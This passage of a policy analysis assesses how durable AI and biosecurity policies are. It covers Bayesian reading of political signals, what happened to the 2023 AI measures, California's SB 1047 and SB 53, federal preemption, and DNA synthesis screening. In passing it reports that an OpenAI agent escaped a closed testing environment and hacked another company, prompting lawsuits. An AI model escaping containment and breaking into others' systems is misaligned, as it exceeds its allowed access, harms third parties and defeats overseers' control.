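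The first figure matches the durability of 0.8 in the quiet case. But the difference of about 40 percentage points may be the better input for a funder, because it excludes laws that would have passed anyway. Using 0.4 would halve the value of the quiet measure. The size of this correction should depend on when the danger comes. If engineered pathogens or advanced AI could cause a catastrophe within ten years, a law that would otherwise have passed in thirty years is no substitute for one that passes now.

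Policies seem to last mainly because people stop thinking about them. Once a referendum is over, both sides lose interest and nobody organises a repeal. Policies that continued to attract interest were only modestly less persistent. This supports giving a prominent issue a lower durability than a quiet one, but it would not justify a drop from 0.8 to 0.25 on its own, so the legal form of the measure has to justify the rest of the drop.

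An executive order on a disputed subject is less likely to last than the average order. Presidents issued nearly 6,500 executive orders between 1937 and January 2021, and about three-quarters have never been revoked. But Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* points out that most orders are routine, and that the rare ones that set policy keep changing. For example, Carter replaced Nixon's order on government secrecy, Reagan replaced Carter's, and Clinton replaced Reagan's. The figure of 0.25 is a guess at how much worse the prospects are for an order on a disputed subject.

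Statutes are not permanent either, so a funder would be mistaken to give every statute a durability of 1. In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) studied US federal programmes and found that terminations and major restructurings were common. They argue that a Congress is most likely to cut or end a programme when its party balance differs greatly from that of the Congress that created the programme.

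A measure can have lasting effects even if it is later cancelled. In 2015 President Obama ordered police forces to return certain military equipment. President Trump revoked the order in 2017, but the Defense Department had already scrapped most of the returned equipment. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), drawing on lessons from the early internet, argues more broadly that early policy choices shape long-term outcomes. If a short-lived AI office trains people who later write a better law, the model's count of the years it was open understates its value. The effects of bad early choices can last just as long.

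### What political signals are worth

Summits, orders and laws are all evidence about whether a window will produce anything lasting, but they are not equally good evidence. Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a probability when new evidence arrives. It compares how often a signal appears when a lasting law is coming with how often it appears when none is:

updated chance of a lasting law = (prior × A) ÷ (prior × A + (1 − prior) × B)

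The prior is the funder's estimate before seeing the signal. A is the chance of seeing the signal if the window will yield a lasting law, and B is the chance of seeing it if the window will not.

If 20 of 100 policy windows yield a lasting law (the numbers are again illustrative), the prior is 20 percent. Leaders hold summits and sign executive orders in 18 of those 20 windows, or 90 percent. They also do so in 48 of the other 80, or 60 percent, because summits and orders are popular and fairly easy to arrange. Of the 66 windows with summits and orders, 18 yield a lasting law, so a funder who sees summits and orders should raise their estimate of the chance of a lasting law from 20 to 27 percent.

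Now suppose the legislature passes a statute that funds something, perhaps a small first programme. This happens in 10 of the 20 successful windows and 4 of the other 80. Ten of those 14 windows yield a lasting law, so the funder's estimate of the chance of one should rise from 20 percent to 71 percent. Although half of the successful windows have no such statute at this stage, it is much stronger evidence because politicians rarely pass one when nothing lasting will follow.

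With these numbers, a funder would learn more from the absence of summits and orders than from their presence. Two of the 20 successful windows lack them, compared with 32 of the other 80, so their absence would lower the estimated chance of success to about 6 percent.

In a busy year, people can also easily count the same evidence several times. Suppose a funder treated the company commitments, the executive order and the Bletchley summit as three independent signals, each as strong as the summits and orders above. Applying Bayes' rule three times would raise the estimate from 20 percent to 46 percent. But the White House arranged the commitments and issued the order, and American officials took part in the summit two days later. If a few leaders' enthusiasm explains all three, the funder learns little more from them together than from the first alone.

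Strong committee support can also be a misleading sign of tractability. A funder who treated PAHPA's renewal as law because the Senate committee had approved it by a wide margin would have been badly wrong.

The most reliable signals usually come late. Once Congress has passed and funded a law, extra work can no longer affect its adoption, though it may still affect how well officials apply it. Other funders will also have seen the news by then, so a funder who waits for a 71 percent chance may end up paying for the crowded case in the table. Moving at 27 percent will often mean backing a window that closes without a lasting law, but it can still be the better choice if the early work is cheap and makes a large difference when a lasting law does result.

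### Preparing for the next window

The model can also put a value on preparing before a window opens. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year of an outbreak that opens a window for biosecurity policy. The chance of at least one over five years is:

1 − 0.9^5 = 0.41, or 41 percent

If having a proposal ready then raises its chance of adoption by 20 percentage points, say from 10 to 30 percent, preparing raises the overall chance by about 8 points (0.41 × 20). These numbers are also illustrative. A comparison with the three cases also has to include durability, because the 8 points measure only the chance of adoption. With durability at 0.25, the gain is about 2 points, twice the gain in the prominent case. But if keeping the proposal ready costs $1 million a year for five years, the gain is only 0.4 points per $1 million, which is less than in the prominent or quiet case and more than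 in the crowded one.

The 10 percent figure has some support. DeLeo and colleagues counted how often new diseases came up in the *Congressional Record*, the published account of what members of Congress say there, over 103 quarters from 1995 to 2020. They compared the counts with case numbers for COVID-19, SARS, bird flu, swine flu, the 2014 Ebola epidemic and smaller Ebola outbreaks. Attention in Congress clearly rose with cases of COVID-19 and bird flu, and less clearly with cases of SARS. Three such rises in just under 26 years imply a chance of about 12 percent a year, or 46 percent over five years. Without SARS, the chance is 8 percent a year, or 33 percent over five.

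This rate measures how often attention rises, so it probably overstates how often policy windows open. An outbreak's severity is a poor predictor even of attention. Bird flu drew attention though it never infected more than 120 people in a year, while the 2009 swine flu made hundreds of thousands ill without a statistically clear effect on the *Congressional Record*.

There is much less evidence for the 20 points. DeLeo and colleagues list eleven federal laws passed in response to COVID-19 between March and August 2020. These provided economic relief, tests, treatment and flexibility in existing programmes, but none was designed to prevent a similar crisis. DeLeo and colleagues were writing in the middle of the pandemic, and Congress did pass some reforms in 2022, though it left the White House's 2021 plan mostly unfunded. A prepared proposal that costs $65 billion probably gains much less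 from a policy window than one that costs almost nothing.

Research on AI policy has the same gap. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists open research questions about "warning shots", incidents that alert people to a larger danger. They include how to prepare for one, whether any low-cost preparations exist, and what has turned past warning shots into useful change. Poliquin, who co-wrote the mass shootings study, told UCLA Anderson Review that he expected better-organised advocates of gun control to be ready with specific policies whenever the issue made news. His expectation is reasonable, but it is not a measured effect on what passes. If a ready proposal adds 5 points instead of 20, the value of preparing falls from 8 points to 2, before allowing for durability.

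### Whether the inputs are too uncertain to use

A sceptic could accept all the arithmetic and still refuse to use it because the inputs are too uncertain. For the prominent measure, the funder might know only that extra work would raise the chance of adoption by 1 to 8 percentage points, and that durability is between 0.1 and 0.5. The gain could then be anything from 0.1 to 4 points, a fortyfold range that includes the results for all three cases.

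The harm a measure would prevent is even harder to estimate, because there are no past human extinctions to learn from. By Ord's estimates, the risk from AI is about three times the risk from engineered pandemics. But if a reporting rule removed a thousandth of the AI risk and a rule on DNA sales removed a hundredth of the pandemic risk, the DNA rule would prevent about three times as much harm. Those fractions are made up, and two experts could easily disagree about either by a factor of ten. An error that large would outweigh the difference between a quiet issue and a prominent one.

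The sceptic's case is strongest when comparing causes. No funder should move a biosecurity programme's budget to AI because one rough estimate came out at 1.0 and another at 0.8. When people rank many uncertain projects, the top one is often there partly because errors inflated its estimate. Someone who already wants to work on AI can also raise the durability estimate from 0.15 to 0.25 without noticing, and that change alone is enough to put the prominent case ahead.

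Some comparisons need much less information. The prominent measure and the crowded measure have the same durability and would prevent the same harm, so both inputs cancel. The prominent measure is four times as good a use of money whether durability is 0.1 or 0.9, as long as extra work raises its chance by 4 points instead of 1. A funder choosing between two projects on the same issue can often ignore the hardest questions and focus on who else is working on each project. Congressional staff can usually say how many groups have sent them draft text on a provision, and whether any of it was usable.

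A funder without explicit estimates still has to decide where the money goes, and will probably give some weight to how often an issue is in the news, treating salience as tractability. Writing down a rough increase in the chance of adoption, and the durability at which the decision would change, at least gives a colleague something specific to dispute. For the first two cases in the table, the question would be whether the prominent measure's durability is above or below 0.2, and the measure's legal form is a reasonable place to start.

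## What remains of the 2023 AI policies

The legal form of the 2023 measures partly predicted which ones would last. Any later president could cancel the executive order, and President Trump did so less than fifteen months after it was issued. The EU's rules for general-purpose models were the hardest to undo, and they now apply. But the British and American institutes also outlasted changes of government, even though they had no basis in statute.

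| 2023 measure | Position in December 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force; the 2026 delays concern high-risk uses of AI | Kept |
| Executive Order 14110 | Trump revoked it in January 2025 and set up voluntary model testing in June 2026 | Repealed, partly replaced |
| US voluntary commitments | Never formally ended; later promises and state laws cover some of the same ground | Partly replaced |
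| UK AI Safety Institute | Now the AI Security Institute, with a narrower mission | Changed |
| US AI Safety Institute | Now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a narrower mission | Changed |
| Bletchley testing arrangement | Companies still choose whether to give governments access | Kept, still voluntary |
| Bletchley Declaration | No formal repeal; later summits moved on to other subjects | Kept on paper |

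### From compulsory reports to voluntary testing

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Under the order's reporting requirement, the Commerce Department had begun demanding information from developers early in 2024. It proposed a permanent regulation that September but had not finished the regulation when Biden left office. The revocation also removed the basis for the provision on screening DNA orders, though Trump returned to that subject in May 2025.

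The AI Now Institute, a research group that wants tougher rules for technology companies, calls the change a total reversal of the federal position. But at least one piece of the order is still in use. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws passed since then with a bipartisan draft in Congress, and all of them define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold Biden's order used. State legislators could copy it without deciding again which models were large enough to worry about.

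In June 2026 Trump signed his own order, which creates a voluntary framework for some developers to share new models with the government before release, so that officials can assess the dangers to national security and cybersecurity. Officials may get to test the actual models, which is potentially more useful than the reports Biden required, but companies are free not to take part.

Nobody formally ended the companies' voluntary commitments of July 2023, which were meant to last until regulation replaced them. Some regulations now cover the same issues, but in the United States they have come from state governments.

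### New names for the two institutes

In February 2025 Britain's Labour government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Four months later the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He made it AI companies' main contact for voluntary testing, told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and asked it to resist foreign regulation he considered burdensome.

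Longtermists lost less than the institutes' new names suggest. The work that ministers and Lutnick cut or played down was mostly on bias and other social harms, while testing for weapons and cyberattacks continued. People who cared most about discrimination had more reason to feel abandoned by the institutes.

The AI Now Institute complains instead that industry was leading the institutes all along. The American one signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and AI Now says that both institutes developed many of their standards with companies or took them from companies. Some of this was unavoidable, since nobody outside the companies had the models. But it means that an institute's survival is weak evidence of its independence, because few people would try to close an institute that never obstructs anyone.

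Congress still has not established CAISI in statute. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House draft of June 2026 includes an older bipartisan proposal to do so, with a director appointed by the commerce secretary. Until Congress passes such a law, the next secretary can rename CAISI again or close it.

Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute, now thinks voluntary testing is enough. "The right thing to do here is not to regulate," he told Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, adding that companies such as OpenAI were working really well with the researchers in London who test their models. Sunak had already said in October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, that Britain would not rush to regulate, so this is a smaller change than the considerable softening Olson describes. He became a paid adviser to Microsoft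 and Anthropic a month before he spoke to Olson. His evidence is that companies have cooperated so far, which does not show what a company would do if a test threatened an expensive release.

### The summits after Bletchley

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced more specific commitments than the Bletchley Declaration. Sixteen companies, including one from China, promised to publish frameworks by the following summit stating which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do if a model came close to posing them. Some companies missed the deadline, and outsiders could point this out because the companies had agreed to a date.

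France held that summit in Paris in February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. Open Philanthropy's chief executive wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) that it "sidelined safety discussions". President Macron used the summit to promote French nuclear electricity for data centres, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. India hosted the next one in February 2026 as the AI Impact Summit, the second in a row without the word "safety" in its title.

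It returned on 9 November 2026 in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

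The missing deadlines matter more than they might in a treaty, which usually has a secretariat or regular meetings where somebody can ask about progress. A declaration often has only its deadlines to hold signatories to their commitments. Without a deadline, a company that has arranged no outside testing by 2028 can say that it still intends to, or use the phrase "where appropriate" to say that testing was not appropriate. The Paris Call also has far fewer signatories than the Bletchley Declaration. The United States and China accepted the Bletchley Declaration but did not sign the Paris Call, and Google and Meta did not sign it either. Shared incident alerts would still be a practical improvement on Bletchley if the signatories set them up.

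### Delays to the EU AI Act

The AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect a year later. Most leading developers signed the code of practice, though Meta refused. The Commission has been able to fine these developers only since August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how strictly it will use that power.

Pressure to weaken the Act was building well before then. The AI Now Institute described European officials who had come to see their own digital rules as a disadvantage. The Commission withdrew a planned law on liability for harm from AI in February 2025, and officials looked for ways to apply the Act that would reduce its effects without changing its wording.

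Legislators eventually changed the text of the EU's AI Act as well. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes an amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, that postpones the duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring. Some of these duties were delayed by sixteen months, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and others by a year, to 2 August 2028. The amendment also tightened the Act by banning apps that create fake nude images of people.

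The delay mostly did not affect the duties longtermists had cared about, which were to test the most powerful models and reduce their risks. Those duties were already in force, and companies had organised themselves to comply. The high-risk duties had not started, which made them much easier to postpone. A funder estimating how long a rule will last should probably give some weight to whether it has begun to apply, as well as to who can repeal it.

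### SB 1047 and the opposition

Congress passed nothing, so American advocates turned to California, where most of the leading developers are based. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass deaths. The state attorney general could have sued a developer whose failures caused such harm.

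The legislature passed the bill in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous.

The AI Now Institute gives a detailed account of the campaign against the bill. OpenAI opposed it, fifteen months after Altman had told the Senate that regulation was essential. Anthropic first objected, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Opposition also came from Democrats, whose party had produced the executive order. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, attacked the bill, and eight Democratic members of Congress told Newsom they were very concerned about its effect on California's innovation economy. Republicans joined in later, and in April 2025 Senator Ted Cruz announced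 an investigation of an AI nonprofit over its use of public money.

Berger wrote in March 2025 that 2024 "saw less policy appetite for AI safety and security than 2023". His examples were the veto and Schumer's Insight Forums, which had led to no meaningful legislation. He also said the lobby against safety regulation had become more explicit, better organised and louder, and that he "didn't predict this degree of countermobilization against safety in advance".

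He offered two explanations that had little to do with advocates' choices. AI had become worth far more, economically and strategically, and the public had seen no large harm from it even as warnings grew louder. But he also wondered about "avoidable oversteps". In a footnote, he said the original version of California's SB 1047 had mobilised some thoughtful and influential opponents, and that opposition from supporters of open-source software had been damaging. Developers who release their models freely cannot recall or shut down other people's copies, so early drafts of the bill looked to them like a ban. Wiener later amended it to meet some of these objections, but many of the people it had alarmed stayed opposed.

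Berger's admission is stronger evidence than most retrospective accounts because it counts against his own organisation's judgement. If the main funder in the field did not foresee the opposition, its 2023 estimates of the backlash term in the model of policy work were probably too low.

### The laws that passed in California and New York

Newsom announced a group of experts along with his veto, and their work became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* describes Wiener's next bill, SB 53, as building on the report's recommendations. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and most of it took effect on 1 January 2026.

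SB 53 applies mainly to frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns. In effect, California made much of what the companies had promised in Seoul legally binding. It left out the audits, shutdown requirement and liability for harm that had divided people over SB 1047.

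Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53 and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois legislators passed a third bill of this kind, SB 315, which also requires outside audits and was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026.

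| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Great American AI Act (House draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Outside audits | Yearly | None | None | Every six months |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training; 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation per day |

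The fines are small. For a company at California's revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, while the EU's Act allows fines of up to 3 percent. For OpenAI or Google, $1 million is trivial. The laws depend more on publicity, employees willing to report violations, and prosecutors.

The first dispute came within six weeks. Nolan (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without keeping to its own safety commitments. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. Under the 2023 commitments, the group could have accused OpenAI of breaking a promise but would have had no state law to cite.

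A much larger test followed in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped from a closed testing environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office) announced that 15 states were demanding answers. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He argues that the company's practices are a public nuisance under state law and wants a judge to make it change them and give up the profits (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI replied that Bonta had singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory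 has identified.

Before states had AI laws, they could use public nuisance, a very old legal idea that covers software as well as polluted rivers. But a nuisance case usually comes after something has gone wrong. SB 53 requires a company to explain its precautions beforehand, which matters more for a catastrophe after which no lawsuit would be possible.

### Federal attempts to override the states

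Federal preemption means a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Technology companies have wanted it for AI since states became the main source of rules. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on most state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Senators tried a five-year compromise, then voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban from the bill.

Few of the 99 senators in that vote were thinking mainly about extinction. Many wanted to protect state laws on children's safety or artists' voices, or the right of states to make laws. Supporters of preemption tried again in November with the annual defence bill. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) describes a letter against preemption from 36 state attorneys general, who stressed the risks to children. Republican leaders left the provision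 out. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* mentions a $150 million lobbying fight over the issue, in which donors linked to effective altruism helped fund a group on the states' side.

Trump then acted alone, ordering the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

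In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat who later introduced the latest PAHPA renewal bill, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would turn much of SB 53 into federal law, add licensed auditors and bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. SB 53 and the RAISE Act probably would not survive, but states could still regulate how companies offer and use AI and enforce general laws, so a nuisance case like Bonta's probably could proceed.

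Under the draft, advocates would gain audits and rules that apply in every state, but states would lose the ability to go further. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, called the draft the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it as written, and asked for narrower preemption and stronger federal powers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

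Senate negotiators discussed a stronger bill after the Hugging Face hack. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on the terms. Developers would have a duty to design their most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to appeal in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The main disagreement was over who would run the safety tests. The Republican leader, John Thune, was negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and with Ted Cruz, who had been investigating an AI nonprofit the year before.

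A power to block releases is close to the licensing that Altman and Graham discussed in May 2023. This time the majority leader took part in the talks, but they came late. On 16 September, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for acting before the November elections as "essentially shut". Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) cast doubt on whether senators could even introduce a bill by then. Congress has passed no general law on advanced AI.

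### Whether advocates moved too early

By December 2024, SB 1047 had been vetoed and Trump was about to take office, so it was reasonable to ask whether advocates had wasted their chance. Anton Leicht, a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) that they had tried to do too much with it, writing that "the policy window was too small for the ambitions thrown at it".

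He argues that AI's most dangerous abilities did not exist yet in 2023, so advocates had to persuade politicians by describing the future. Researchers hedged carefully, but politicians in short meetings remembered only the dire scenario. Some came away thinking that AI would soon help people make pathogens, and the advocates lost credibility when later studies found little added risk from the models of the day. He adds that rules against future dangers cause paperwork and delay immediately, while their benefit is that a disaster does not happen.

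Safety advocates joined a broad coalition to save the EU's AI Act in late 2023, but the coalition's other demands were unpopular with industry and the political right. In California, the actors' union supported SB 1047, which let opponents describe the bill as an attempt to slow AI down to protect jobs. Critics on the other side called the same policies a gift to the big developers. Leicht expected SB 1047's opponents to be more effective next time because they now knew each other and which arguments worked.

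He thought advocates should have put their effort into institutions such as the safety institutes. These had built up expertise, attracted little organised opposition and would have authority when the dangers became concrete. Advocates could have spent the first window funding them, writing them into law and protecting them from partisan fights.

The institutes' later history mostly supports him. Both survived hostile or indifferent politicians, and the 2026 House draft would have companies send their incident reports to CAISI. He was also right that the American institute was vulnerable because it was tied to a contested executive order, and that it needed a statute, which it still lacks.

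Leicht's prediction about the opposition was less accurate. California's next bill, SB 53, became law within a year. The opponents did come back stronger, but they put much of their effort into preemption, and they lost in the Senate and again over the defence bill. It is fair to object that SB 53 passed because it required so little, but it is still a binding law on frontier developers, the kind of measure that Leicht thought advocates had pushed too soon.

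There is also a good case that the defeat of SB 1047 helped the later transparency law pass. The veto led directly to the expert report, which became the basis for a bill Newsom could sign without appearing to reverse himself. Legislators had already argued about definitions and thresholds, and knew which provisions the companies would fight hardest. This fits Kingdon's account of "softening", in which the policy that finally passes is a reduced version. It also fits the evidence from state referendums, where supporters of narrowly defeated policies often won later. But nobody can show that the defeat was necessary. If Wiener had started with a transparency bill in 2024, he might have got the same law a year earlier and made fewer enemies.

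Leicht's argument is harder to make about Europe. If advocates there had waited for the risks to become tangible, they would have been asking for new duties in 2025, when officials were trying to remove old ones. Advocates lost goodwill over the Act, as he says, but its rules are in force.

Leicht accepted that his advice depended on there being another chance. If 2023 had been the only chance before AI became dangerous, he wrote, advocates should have pushed harder. Another chance did come, but a funder in 2023 could not have known that it would. Leicht has since argued in *The Flood* that the safety movement has committed itself too heavily to a single political bet, because too few of its organisations have experienced political staff.

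### Large demands and small ones

Trevor Levin, who worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, had made a related point about tactics. He thought some advocates relied too much on the idea of widening the Overton window, the range of respectable opinion. Many justified ambitious proposals this way, reasoning that even a failed radical demand makes the next one look moderate. But a radical demand can also make the person who proposes it look unreasonable, and make the idea harder for more careful allies to support.

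He had noticed that effective people in Washington tended to look for small wins. Each win is worth having and leaves less to ask for next time. He admitted that he knew of little systematic evidence either way, and that a movement might need people taking both approaches.

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks the last three years prove the opposite. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, she recalls AI safety experts telling her that a pause was all but impossible, and says the idea has since moved quickly into the mainstream. She thinks that once a cause starts to win, people forget how much resistance it has overcome. Others who fear extinction have complained that SB 1047 was too modest, because a bill built around safety reports implied that reports could handle the danger.

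California's experience fits both theories. SB 53 may have looked moderate to Newsom because SB 1047 came first, which is how the Overton window is supposed to work. Berger's footnote suggests that the first draft of SB 1047 also created opponents who remained opposed after Wiener amended it, as Levin warned. Elmore's evidence is weaker than it sounds because AI was becoming much more capable while a pause became easier to discuss, and that could have changed people's minds without any campaign.

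### A second window

In Washington, the 2023 opening for AI policy closed during 2024. The Insight Forums produced no legislation, the politicians who had wanted safety rules lost interest or left office, and by the middle of 2025 Congress was voting on whether to stop the states from regulating AI. In Europe, the opening lasted just long enough for legislators to adopt the AI Act. State legislators passed their laws after attention had fallen, when they already had a bill text and a reason to try again.

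Attention to AI rose again in 2026. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* credits Anthropic's Fable 5 model with opening a brief window for AI policy, but warns that policymakers were still worried about the wrong risks. After the Hugging Face hack, Leong (2026) wrote in *What should the EA community be doing now* that the window was open again but would not stay open forever, just as it had not after ChatGPT. Someone replied that the hack was the first AI development their mother had heard of.

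This is better described as a second window than as a reopening of the first. ChatGPT had impressed people, but the hack was an actual failure of control, which advocates in 2023 could only describe as a possibility. Leading Republicans who had resisted regulation were now negotiating over it. Much of the earlier preparation was still useful, though, because the negotiators could borrow from working institutes and three years of draft laws.

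So far the second window has produced lawsuits, a voluntary testing scheme, the Paris Call and several drafts. Summits and orders are still weak evidence of lasting law, as they were in 2023. The elections may matter more. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) predicts that the Democrats, who will control both chambers of Congress from January, will bring tougher oversight and perhaps a federal standard, but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and as of mid-September the Senate negotiators had not published a text.

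## Biosecurity rules that advanced through AI policy

AI governance and biosecurity compete for the same longtermist money, but work on one can also make work on the other more productive. The clearest example is nucleic acid synthesis screening, which means checking orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and the customers who place them, for signs of danger. In 2006, a federal advisory board proposed requiring government-funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen. The proposal became federal policy only after President Biden included it in his 2023 executive order on AI.

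### What suppliers check

Researchers buy synthetic DNA online by sending a supplier the sequence they want. Some suppliers screen orders with software that compares the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, an expert reviews the order, and the supplier checks who the customer is and what the DNA is for. The supplier can then ship the order, ask for more evidence or refuse, and it can report a suspicious customer to the FBI. Companies that sell benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, can build similar checks into the machines.

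In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) call synthesis the key chokepoint for preventing misuse because it turns a digital sequence into physical material. This is also why synthesis matters for AI policy, since someone who gets information from a chatbot still has to obtain the material.

Gene synthesis companies began screening orders on their own initiative. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the concern behind screening to 2002, when scientists in New York built a working poliovirus without starting from a live one. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to buy a short, harmless piece of the smallpox genome. Five suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed to screen orders and keep records for eight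 years. The US health department published voluntary guidance in 2010.

Voluntary screening left gaps mainly because it cost money. The price of DNA kept falling while the experts who checked flagged orders remained expensive, so these checks took up a growing share of a careful supplier's costs, and careless suppliers could charge less. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed a cheaper system with no human review, but they withdrew it within about two months, after critics said it was less effective than what many firms already did. Suppliers also had no official list of dangerous sequences, so two careful companies could reach different decisions about the same order.

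By 2024 most large American suppliers screened orders, but smaller ones were inconsistent. Screening looks much worse worldwide. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it, so the true share is probably higher.

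Even suppliers that screen may miss dangerous orders. In a 2024 test that Epstein and colleagues describe, 36 of 38 companies were willing to sell DNA from which a skilled laboratory could have reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus. The consortium called the test misleading because, it said, the companies knew the orders came from people connected with prominent laboratories at MIT. If so, the result is weaker evidence of how those companies would have treated a stranger.

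### From the AI order to a condition of research funding

Biden's order told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a screening framework and told agencies that fund research to make their grantees buy only from suppliers that followed it. NIST was to develop technical standards with the industry, and the Department of Homeland Security was to test how well screening worked.

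Very little of this was new. Besides the 2006 proposal, a 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research centre, had pointed out that federally funded scientists were a very large share of American gene synthesis customers. A rule about where they bought synthetic DNA would therefore give suppliers a strong reason to screen. The health department had been revising its guidance since 2020 and published the new version in the same month as the AI order. Members of Congress had introduced two bills on gene synthesis in July 2023, but neither became law. The AI order allowed these ideas to advance without a vote in Congress. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, since the proposal was already developed when concern about AI created the opening.

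Some of the preparation was already about AI. In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Representative Anna Eshoo urged White House officials to address the biosecurity risks of AI. She later sponsored one of the 2023 bills.

Mehta and Hopkins use Kingdon's three streams to explain the recent activity. They count 18 federal actions on screening since 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. Their count includes letters, reports and a press release as well as orders, so it measures interest better than legal force. Fifteen of the 18 came after ChatGPT's release, but only four have AI in their titles. Mehta and Hopkins also credit COVID-19, intelligence reports of foreign bioweapons programmes and the industry's support. AI policy probably explains the timing and form of the first binding rule, but it is unlikely to explain the whole increase in activity.

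In April 2024, OSTP published its framework for screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and it revised the framework that September. From 26 April 2025, scientists with federal grants were to buy only from suppliers that declared they screened orders. Nobody had yet built a system to check those declarations. NIST and Homeland Security had not finished the standards and tests when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025.

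On 5 May 2025, nine days after the framework's start date, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety of biological research. It directed OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and to plan for extending screening beyond federally funded work. The administration's AI Action Plan supported screening again that July. Screening had lost its place in AI policy but gained support from Republicans who wanted tighter control of dangerous experiments, which is probably why it outlasted Biden's order. The requirement to report on large AI models had no second group of supporters.

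The change of order still caused a long delay. OSTP's replacement was due in August 2025 and arrived 15 months late. In the meantime, researchers told Epstein and colleagues they were confused about the rules. Some thought the health department's 2023 guidance still applied, while others thought the cancelled framework had replaced it.

### The national policy of November 2026

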